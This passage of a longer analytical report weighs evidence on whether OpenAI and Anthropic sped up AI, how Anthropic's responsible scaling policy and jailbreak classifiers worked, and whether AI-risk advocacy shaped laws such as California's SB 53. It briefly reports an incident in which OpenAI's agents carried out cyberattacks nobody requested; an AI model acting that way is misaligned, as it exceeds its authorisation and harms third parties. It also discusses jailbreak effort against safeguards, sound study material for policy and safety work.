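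Hao found that other companies were slow to follow OpenAI. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, urged colleagues to pool their computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't act on this until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Meta's leaders turned down researchers who asked for similar resources, and large Chinese companies treated such models as one project among many. Some of Anthropic's critics conclude that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

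Defenders reply that somebody else would soon have done the same. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017. Earlier that year, another Google team had described language models with up to 137 billion parameters, although these used only a small part of the network at a time. Researchers at Baidu, a Chinese company, also showed in 2017 that errors fall predictably as training data grows. So people outside OpenAI had the design and the idea of scaling it up before GPT-2. But publishing a result costs far less than risking millions of dollars on one model, and Hao's evidence is about who was willing to take that risk.

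How long the world would have waited depends on how many organisations might have made the bet. Suppose each had a 20% chance of doing so in any year. With one organisation, the average wait would be five years. With five deciding independently, the chance that at least one would act in a given year would be 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%, and the average wait would be a year and a half. In practice their decisions wouldn't have been independent, because they all knew that nobody had yet proved that scale would be worth the investment. But chips were getting cheaper, which would have made the bet more attractive every year.

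Budget requests from before GPT-2 would help to settle the dispute. The delay would probably have been short if managers at Google, DeepMind, Meta or Baidu were already approving much larger language models in 2018, and longer if they kept rejecting them. Their later decisions are less useful as evidence because by then they had seen OpenAI's results. For example, DeepMind invested heavily in language models before ChatGPT, announcing one with 280 billion parameters in 2021. But Hao reports that DeepMind had decided to put more resources into such models because of GPT-3.

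Google's leaders held back even after GPT-3 had shown that the method worked, which is the best evidence that large language models would have arrived much later without OpenAI. OpenAI therefore probably brought them forward by a year or more, but the claim that it was several years is largely a guess.

This is evidence about OpenAI and about what Anthropic's founders did while they worked there, not about Anthropic's own effect. Hao has also reported that OpenAI's managers hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic helped start the AI boom before it had released a product. But OpenAI had already trained the model behind ChatGPT, so the rumour may have brought the release forward by only a few months.

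### Does it matter if AI came sooner?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

If that is right, the most valuable time is the period between the first models worth studying and the first that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that without these companies, models worth studying would have arrived in 2028 and catastrophically dangerous ones in 2033. If the companies brought both dates forward by three years, safety researchers would still have five years to study models before the dangerous ones arrived. But if competition brought the dangerous models forward by another two years, researchers would have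 only three.

Amodei has an interest in this argument, since it implies the early speed-up did little harm. It also leaves out governments, which can use extra years to pass laws and train officials even when models are weak. Some defenders go further and say earlier releases helped, because the public and safety researchers could start adapting while models were still fairly harmless. Whether this benefit outweighs the lost time depends on how well both groups used the early warning.

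### What Anthropic's policy changed inside the company

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), which linked dangerous abilities in its models to the safeguards it would need before going further. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a detailed account of what the policy did. Karnofsky helped to devise the idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the policy's latest revision and is married to the company's president. Karnofsky therefore knows the policy very well but also has a stake in how it is judged.

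Karnofsky's main example of success is protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic wanted to stop people from using its models to help make chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers developed classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for such help, largely because the policy put pressure on them. Other staff then had to build the classifiers into products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get companies that resold Anthropic's models to use the classifiers too. Karnofsky believes that without a declared goal, only some departments would have made this a priority, and the models would have been much easier to jailbreak.

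The dates fit this account. Anthropic published its research on the classifiers early in 2025, and that May it activated the policy's stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. If it had been using the classifiers before it had a policy, Karnofsky's explanation would fail a hoop test. But Anthropic might have built them without the policy, because a company whose model helped someone make a weapon could expect lawsuits and new regulation. Minutes showing that managers refused to fund the work until the policy required it would be much stronger evidence.

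Even if the policy improved protection, the improvement may be too small to matter. A critic who replied to Karnofsky estimated that jailbreaking almost any model would take about ten hours' effort, which would hardly delay someone serious about building a biological weapon. The critic had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject and admitted that the estimate might be wrong. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result justified the work that went into it.

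The results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes models harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that this took attention from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether they were supposed to be able to stop an expert colleague from stealing a model.

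Karnofsky thinks the policy created bad incentives at higher levels of capability. People generally understood it to mean that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its models against hackers working for governments. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing development or coming close to it, perhaps for years. If staff had concluded that a model had reached the next threshold, they might have forced their own company to stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were still below the threshold, but he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision.

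People don't usually volunteer that their employer had a motive to understate risks, so this admission deserves some weight. But it also supports the revision Karnofsky was defending, which removed that motive by removing the commitment to pause, so it is weaker evidence than an admission that helped nobody's case. Early drafts of the company's risk assessments would show whether staff softened their conclusions.

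### Did other companies copy the policy?

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind and that 11 others had followed by early 2026. One would expect this from a race to the top, but other people were promoting the same idea at the same time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
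| 2023 | Karnofsky and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea and pitch it |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP |
| November 2023 | The British government holds the first AI Safety Summit, after asking companies to publish their safety policies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish such frameworks |
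| February 2025 | The deadline for that promise arrives with a summit in Paris. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft publish frameworks around this time |

Anthropic published first, which is consistent with OpenAI having copied it, but also with METR having persuaded several companies, of which Anthropic was the quickest. Suppose there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would publish by the end of 2023 if it was copying Anthropic, and a 40% chance if it was responding only to METR and the British government. The fact that OpenAI published by then would favour copying by just 1.25 to 1.

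OpenAI's statements at the time are slightly more informative. Before the British summit, OpenAI announced that it was writing a "risk-informed development policy" and explained why it preferred that name to "responsible scaling policy". Its staff therefore knew about the idea behind Anthropic's policy, but they could have learned about it from METR or from the British government, which had asked companies about "responsible capability scaling".

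The summits probably explain much of the later spread. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit, and several large companies published theirs close to the Paris deadline. But if officials asked for these frameworks because Anthropic had shown that a leading company would accept one, the summits helped spread Anthropic's example and were not purely a confounder. Officials' drafts from the summer of 2023 would show whether they had the idea before Anthropic published.

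METR could also have taken its proposal to another company first. Companies are easier to persuade once one of them has adopted a new idea, so Anthropic probably brought the frameworks about sooner and influenced their content. It is less likely that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have published no frameworks without Anthropic. CA23 also says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which is a notable concession from a critic, though not independent evidence.

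Publishing a framework also doesn't necessarily reduce risk, since a company can copy the format and leave out anything that would cost it money. To show that the race to the top works as Amodei describes, researchers would need to find a rival that adopted a costly safeguard after losing recruits or customers to Anthropic. Recruiters at OpenAI and Google presumably know why candidates turned them down, so researchers could ask them.

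### From company policy to law

One of Karnofsky's original hopes was that governments would make companies' voluntary practices legally required. He thinks a requirement to have something like an RSP is now a substantial part of the most promising AI regulation, and Williams and Freund agree that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators seem to find it easier to require what companies already do, because nobody can then say it is impossible.

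Basing laws on what companies already do also limits what the strategy can achieve, because if companies adopt only the safeguards that are easy for them, the laws will require no more than that. Karnofsky acknowledges that governments have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under particular conditions.

Anthropic also influences legislation directly, and people disagree about whether it makes laws stronger. Amodei reports that the company supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be more open about safety (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). Critics point to a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which was leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz judges that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads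 Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wants in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it dropped this commitment. It kept its existing safeguards, but turned some of the stronger safeguards it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

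Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first, because they think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They concluded that it is better to be honest than to leave a promise in place that one won't carry out.

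The old policy already had an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this when another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the commitment was firm. The critic who replied to Karnofsky wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

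The change doesn't undo what the policy had already achieved. If a declared goal made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, they still are. But some people supported the company because they expected it to stop when its models became too dangerous, and they now have less reason to expect that.

Anthropic's dropping of the commitment is also evidence about whether competition weakens a company's promises. Suppose Anthropic had an 80% chance of dropping it by 2026 if competition weakens promises, and a 40% chance if it doesn't, since careful people also correct badly designed policies. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which would raise a 50% probability that competition weakens promises to 67%. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and attributes it mainly to design flaws in the policy. But one of those flaws was that pausing alone would greatly harm the company for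 little public benefit, so Karnofsky's explanation overlaps with that of the critics.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before having to act on it, so we will never know whether it would have paused, and nobody can count the promise as a restraint that worked. Karnofsky thought that waiting until the last moment to drop it would have sent other companies a worse signal, and he may be right.

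### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also said the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", lobbied for regulation that served its interests, and used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

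The signatories disagree about much. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Geoffrey Irving, who once brought the argument for larger language models from OpenAI to DeepMind. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that people who want to build AI as fast as possible signed alongside safety researchers. Such a broad group is harder to dismiss as a single faction, but its members may have signed for different reasons, and some run AI companies.

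Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledge, but it did so fairly openly. It announced the new policy, and Karnofsky published a long defence of it the same day. Amodei has never hidden the tension between warning about AI and trying to lead the field. Some suspect that safety was only ever a marketing device, but Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. That is good evidence that they were sincere at the start, though sincere people can still make AI more dangerous.

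The statement's conclusion, that Anthropic is not a safe company, is also compatible with Amodei's claim that the world is safer with Anthropic in it. A careful driver in a dangerous race may make a crash less likely than a reckless driver would, but could still kill someone. Mowshowitz likewise writes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

### Calling for a slower pace

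In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Of these measures, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. By the time Amodei published his November essay, the evaluators had begun work, and Anthropic was proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

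Defenders can count these essays as a benefit of having a safety-minded company at the front. Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw, since nobody can say it is only trying to stop others from winning. An appeal from a university or a small charity might have attracted much less attention. On that view, Anthropic had to compete to have this influence.

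Critics say Anthropic is asking others to help solve a problem that it made worse. According to CA23, Anthropic's real plan is to build the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and use its lead to do safety research. The essay predicts that this lead will be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have accelerated the whole industry for several years to gain a few weeks of extra safety work, unless it can persuade rivals to slow down.

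Others seem to be moving in the same direction. A White House accord has since recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI also wants to pace AI development, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But the cyberattacks caused widespread alarm at about the same time, and might have produced the same response without Amodei's essay. Drafts of the accord that cite Anthropic's proposal would be evidence of its influence, while drafts written before September would be evidence against it.

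### What should change each side's mind?

Defenders and critics of these companies can each fit most events to their own view, though some findings would be harder to explain away. If Anthropic releases a powerful model, for example, defenders see a careful company staying influential, while critics see another step in the race.

| Finding | Whose case it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Before GPT-2, another company had approved the money for a language model as large as GPT-3 | Critics who think OpenAI brought such models forward by years |
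| Before GPT-2, other companies repeatedly refused to fund such a model even though they could afford it | Defenders who say somebody else would soon have built one |
| OpenAI or Google DeepMind had a full draft of its safety framework before Anthropic published | Defenders who credit Anthropic's example |
| A rival's records show that it adopted a costly safeguard to stop losing staff to Anthropic | Critics who think the race to the top is only branding |
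| Anthropic holds back a profitable model for safety reasons while rivals release theirs | Critics who think it will always put competition first |
| Anthropic releases a model that its own risk report rates as too dangerous | Defenders who rely on its restraint |

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks highly of Anthropic assuming its methods can solve the problem, but thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if they can't. CA23 allows that Anthropic's strategy might be the best one if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. Evidence that safety methods keep working as models become more capable should therefore make critics view the company more favourably, if it comes from tests the methods could have failed.

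The opposite result should count against Anthropic. Amodei writes that the company believes AI can be built safely, and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Outsiders could hold it to that more easily if it published a list of test results that would make it stop.

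## Did public advocacy about AI risk change policy?

Critics of Anthropic say its founders could have campaigned for limits on advanced AI instead of building it. Whether that would have done more good depends partly on whether such campaigns change what governments do. Since 2023, people worried about AI risk have published open letters, met officials, held protests and drafted bills. Governments have also passed some laws, but it is hard to tell how much the campaigns influenced them.

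Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt point out in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) that advocates can't measure their results each day, as a food bank can by counting the people it feeds. A campaign may seem to achieve nothing for decades and then suddenly succeed. American health care reform passed in 2010 after decades of work, a public failure in the early 1990s and hundreds of millions of dollars of spending. So many groups had contributed that nobody could say whose work had been decisive.

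Environmentalists ran a similar campaign for a limit on carbon emissions. They had the support of large businesses and a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the two campaigns may have ended differently mainly because of luck. If so, a funder would have learned nothing useful by copying the first campaign and avoiding the methods of the second.

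Opponents also respond to advocacy, and a tactic can stop working once everyone uses it, as happened with flooding Congress with phone calls. An intermediate success, such as a modest law, may make the final goal harder to reach because it can satisfy politicians, exhaust its campaigners and alarm opponents.

For these reasons Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge organisations by how well they adapt over many years, rather than grade single campaigns. Other contributors to the Stanford Social Innovation Review disagreed that evaluating advocacy is more art than science. One alternative, *Assessing Advocacy*, rates projects on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing. This checklist may help a funder choose a campaign, but a campaign can meet all nine conditions and still make no difference if the law would have passed anyway. Judging organisations also has a weakness,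 because a funder who knows which groups were on the winning side will tend to think they adapted well.

Advocacy can succeed by preventing a change in policy. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Groups worried about AI risk had opposed the moratorium, but so had many state officials who wanted to keep their powers. If the campaigners helped, they did so by keeping the law as it was, and that kind of success is easy to overlook or exaggerate.

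### What rain revealed about protests

A campaign is easier to judge if its strength varied between places for reasons unrelated to politics. On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement. If places with large rallies later voted more Republican, that might be only because they were already becoming more conservative.

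Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, got around this problem by using the weather. They compared 588 counties where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day with 2,170 drier ones, allowing for how likely rain was in each county at that time of year. The two groups had voted similarly in earlier elections. This is a natural experiment, a situation in which chance sorts people or places much as a researcher would. Rain roughly halved attendance, and the dry places went on to differ in other ways:

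| Outcome | Difference where the rally day was dry |
|---|---|
| Share of the population at the 2009 rallies | +0.082 percentage points |
| Strong support for the Tea Party in October 2010 | +5.7 points, from an average of 12% |
| Share of the population voting Republican in the 2010 House elections | +1.04 points, from an average of 15% |
| Share of the population voting Democratic | No clear difference |
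| Conservative votes cast by the district's representative in 2010 | About one more in 24 |

Dividing the extra Republican voters by the extra protesters gives

votes per protester = 1.04/0.082 ≈ 13.

The margin of error runs from roughly 4 to 21, but even the lower figure means protesters influenced people who had stayed at home. As a check, the researchers pretended the rallies had taken place on other days between 1980 and 2008. Rain on those days never seemed to have such a large combined effect.

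The figure of 13 votes depends on the assumption that rain affected later politics only by changing how many people came. That could be wrong, because rain may also make the people who come less enthusiastic and lead newspapers to send fewer reporters. If so, some of the 1.04 points came from mood or publicity, and dividing by attendance gives each protester too much credit. The simpler conclusion, that good weather for the rallies helped the Republicans, doesn't need this assumption.

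Madestam and colleagues also estimate that the rallies brought Republicans between 3.2 and 5.8 million votes nationwide. This figure is much less certain, because it assumes that every protester had the same effect as those whom rain would have kept at home. And if television coverage of the rallies influenced voters equally in wet and dry counties, a comparison between counties would miss that effect.

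The best-known campaigns about AI risk relied mainly on national and international publicity. An open letter reaches every county and parliament on the same day, so nobody can compare places that received it with places that did not.

### From ChatGPT to the British summit

The main events came close together:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
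| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| April 2023 | Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a global AI summit |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war |
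| June 2023 | The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announces an AI summit |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

*Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of why experts signed the pause letter, calls the public reaction to it "explosive". Suppose a researcher finds that members of a parliament gave five speeches about AI risk in February 2023 and 50 in April. The letter could have caused the increase, but so could GPT-4, which came out only eight days before it. Daily counts wouldn't help much to separate their effects, because politicians may take weeks to react to a new product.

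The letter was also partly a reaction to GPT-4, so it may have been one of the ways GPT-4 affected politics. And if either the products or the letters alone would have been enough to make governments act, taking away the letters would not have changed the result.

To separate the effect of advocacy from that of the AI products, an evaluator needs evidence that the products alone would not have produced. Officials can say what changed their minds, although they may prefer to name a respectable source. Dated drafts show whether an idea came before or after a letter, and meeting records show who had a chance to persuade whom. Shared wording can also be informative if it is unusual. An odd definition or a copied mistake in a bill would be nearly conclusive evidence of influence, but a phrase like "catastrophic risk" means little because many people use it.

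Some of these traces exist for the European Union, whose parliament was working on the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reports that the new systems led members to reconsider the act and postpone a committee vote planned for 26 April, but doesn't mention the pause letter as a reason. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), the 12 members who wanted a summit began with recent advances in AI before writing that they "took note" of the letter. They shared some of its concerns, rejected its "more alarmist statements", and promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT.

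Suppose there was a 90% chance that these politicians would mention the letter if it had influenced them, and a 60% chance if it had not, since everyone in their field was discussing it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so a mention raises the probability that the letter influenced them from 50% to 60%. One of them, Dragoş Tudorache, gave slightly better evidence. DP Tribune's *EU seeks AI regulation* quotes him calling the letter "another signal" that AI needed serious political attention, and "another" suggests that it added to a concern he already had.

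The governments of the EU's member states had agreed in December 2022, more than three months before the letter, that the act should cover general-purpose AI. The idea therefore can't have come from the letter, though the letter may have helped make the rules stricter or more urgent.

The claim that the extinction statement introduced the British government to the idea of existential threats from AI fails a hoop test, because Sunak had discussed such threats six days before the statement came out. *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the government's account of his meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

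The statement on extinction risk from AI could still have made the idea harder to ignore. Sunak shared it online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In October, he quoted it in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). The quotation shows only that his speechwriters found the statement useful, but his explanation is more informative. He said that when so many of the biggest developers warn of these risks, leaders have a responsibility to act.

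The heads of all three companies had signed the statement, but they had already told Sunak about the risks in person. The campaigners' contribution was therefore a public, collective warning that included scientists with nothing to sell. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) recalls that policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, and mentions both the statement and the new chatbots. A dated proposal for the summit would help settle whether the statement prompted it. If officials wrote one before 30 May, the statement can at most have helped get it approved.

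Campaigners seem to have had limited direct access to officials in Brussels. According to figures quoted in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Counting meetings doesn't measure influence, because one meeting may matter more than several others combined. But if campaigners changed the Commission's position that year, they probably did it mostly through the press, members of parliament or scientists the officials trusted.

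The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group that has since closed, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. The group's own staff say that congressional offices accepted its changes to three draft bills. Claims like this are easy to check by comparing the drafts from before and after, but the changes affect policy only if the bills pass.

### Changed opinions and changed laws

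Researchers can test the effect of a message by choosing at random who sees it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that did this, with 10,800 people in total. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about harms that AI already causes.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that virtually all critics of the 2023 letters thought the letters neglected AI's existing social problems. If such messages drew public concern away from those problems, the experiments should have shown it. But the experiments don't test whether the letters drew politicians' time away, and that time is more limited than the public's capacity for concern.

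Experiments also tend to overstate a message's effect, because the participants have to read it. Even long personal conversations usually have small effects. The think-tank essay cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of public opinion to about the 53rd.

Polls measure what people think but not why they think it. *Measuring the Machine* mentions a survey of 2,407 paid American respondents in which 59% supported the pause letters. Many of them may have been thinking about the subject for the first time, and agreeing with a proposal takes less effort than voting for it. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025. GPT-4 and both letters were released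 between the first two of these polls, so the polls can't show which of them caused the increase. Concern then hardly changed for two years, although campaigners and AI companies were both much more active.

What people say when asked about AI risk may not show how much they care about it, and politicians have little reason to act on a worry that voters have only when a pollster brings it up. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that by mid-2026 AI still barely appeared in most polls that ask people to name the most important issues, though it was climbing fast.

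Politicians' public statements have changed more clearly. The same essay counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three who push for safety even when it hurts them somewhat. The author argues that funders should put more money into advocacy, and admits a stake in that conclusion. The low count supports this conclusion better than the high one does, so others should repeat the low count before relying on it.

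Public opinion about AI can change without the law changing, and the reverse is also true. Most people might want stricter rules and never get them, or a legislature might pass a strict law that few voters have heard of.

### How California got an AI safety law

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, was one of the bill's sponsors, so campaigners about AI risk clearly helped to write and promote it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and to be able to switch off the models they controlled.

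The legislature passed the bill, but *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many technology companies, including OpenAI, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also set up a group of experts to recommend a better approach.

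Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The early version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing centre. In June the governor's experts recommended whistleblower protections and transparency requirements, and in July Wiener added transparency rules to the bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The law requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage risk, explain how they assess catastrophic dangers and report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) calls it a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047.

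Campaigners can say that without SB 1047 there would have been no veto, no group of experts and no SB 53, and the sequence of events supports them. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* recounts that Newsom announced the group along with the veto, and that when Wiener introduced SB 53, he said he was following the group's work closely. Newsom also wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. His remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a governor who vetoes a popular bill has good reason to be polite about it.

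Companies can say that SB 53 mostly requires what they were already doing, and that they defeated the liability rules. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener confirms much of this, describing the law as turning developers' voluntary commitments into legal requirements. This also fits Karnofsky's claim that companies' own safety policies gave legislators something to build on. KQED was more critical, headlining its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

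Newsom can say he stopped a bad bill and got a better one. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), presents the law as protecting the public while helping the state's AI industry. Wiener can say he kept going after a defeat, and he also thanked the governor for the experts' help.

All of them may be right. If the law needed a defeated bill, some existing company practices and a governor willing to sign, then it would have failed without any one of these, and each party can claim full credit. They are also using different baselines. SB 53 looks like a gain for people worried about AI risk when compared with no campaign, but a loss when compared with a signed SB 1047.

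The claim that SB 1047 led to SB 53 is among the best supported in the history of AI advocacy, because each step left a public record. It is less clear how long California would have waited without SB 1047. New York was considering a similar law at the time, and AI improved a great deal between the two bills, so legislators might have acted anyway. The most useful evidence would be records of what Newsom's advisers were planning before SB 1047 reached his desk. If they already meant to convene experts and propose transparency rules, the campaign had much less effect.

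The law's passage also does not show that it made AI safer. To show that it did, an evaluator would want to find a developer that fixed a problem because it would otherwise have had to disclose it.

### Judging campaign groups in the 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 midterm elections to Congress, the AI industry and people worried about AI risk each set up groups to spend money on candidates. It is hard to tell whether AI decided any votes, and any it did decide may not have been about its greatest dangers. A voter may care about AI because of a lost job or a nearby data centre without ever having heard a warning about extinction.

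It is tempting to judge these groups by how many of their candidates won, but a group can back winners without helping them win.

Suppose a group supports 20 Democrats and five Republicans in close races, in a year when Democrats win 80% of such races. It should expect 17 wins out of 25 even if its money has no effect. A group that supported five Democrats and 20 Republicans should expect only eight. The first group will look far more effective, though the two differ only in whom they backed. Groups also choose candidates who are likely to win, which makes their records look even better.

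A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with the results of similar candidates in the same party whom no AI group supported. Primaries would be more informative than the general election, because a national swing towards one party can't explain why one Democrat beat another. Surveys asking voters for their reasons would also help, although people are not very good at knowing why they voted as they did.

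Safety groups may gain influence if members of Congress believe that opposing AI safety loses elections, even if that belief is false. An evaluator could check whether members whose opponents received money from safety groups change how they vote on AI in 2027, compared with members in similar districts whose opponents did not.

### Did it help to ask for a pause?

Nobody carried out the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for. The European Parliament's negotiators rejected the idea within weeks, according to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023). Sunak said in October that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and the summit did not aim for binding rules, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Leading companies instead agreed to give governments more access to their models for testing.

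Few organisations have taken up the underlying worry either. The think-tank essay reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. These counts may understate the concern, because some groups hide it. The essay describes how about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission because they feared officials would stop reading.

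Defenders reply that people who ask for a pause make smaller demands sound moderate. The European members' letter fits this, since it dismissed the alarm but agreed with the pause letter's "core message". So does the British government's record of the November summit, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, which says that restrictions on frontier AI development may be suitable, or "potentially even a pause" to some aspects of it. Few officials would have put that in writing a year earlier. But GPT-4 also came out during that year, and it might have made the same sentence acceptable without the advocacy.

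Evaluators can check the defenders' theory. If it is right, politicians who had opposed moderate rules before the letter should have come to accept them afterwards, and should have described them in private as an alternative to a pause. If the same people supported the same rules before and after, the letter didn't widen the range of policies they would accept. In Europe, the governments' agreement of December 2022 suggests that at least some support for moderate rules predated the letter.

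Asking for a lot can also provoke resistance. *Measuring the Machine* records that the letters outraged some AI ethics researchers. One critic, Bryson, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference", and others pointed out that some prominent signatories ran the companies that could have paused. In California, SB 1047 alarmed well-known Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi, according to KQED. The industry later paid for its own campaign groups, whose founding documents might show whether they were set up in response to bills like SB 1047. Without such evidence, it is just as plausible that an industry with so much money at stake would have gone into politics whatever its critics did.

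Earlier warnings about AI may have backfired in a way that mattered more. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI took them seriously and responded by trying to build AI first. If OpenAI then brought large language models forward by a year or more, the people who gave those warnings may have helped speed up the technology they feared. Letters and diaries from before 2015 could show how much the warnings influenced the founders, who might have gone into AI anyway because they found it exciting or expected it to make money.

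## How can a strategy be set up so that it can be judged later?

Arguments about chip controls, AI companies and advocacy often depend on what people expected at the time, but few of those people left a record that outsiders can read. People planning a new strategy can avoid this problem with fairly little effort, because the most useful records are the ones they make before they act.

Suppose a charity with $2 million wants a country's parliament to require AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours. One such incident would be an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. The regulator could then warn other developers before the same fault affects them.

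### What to write down before acting

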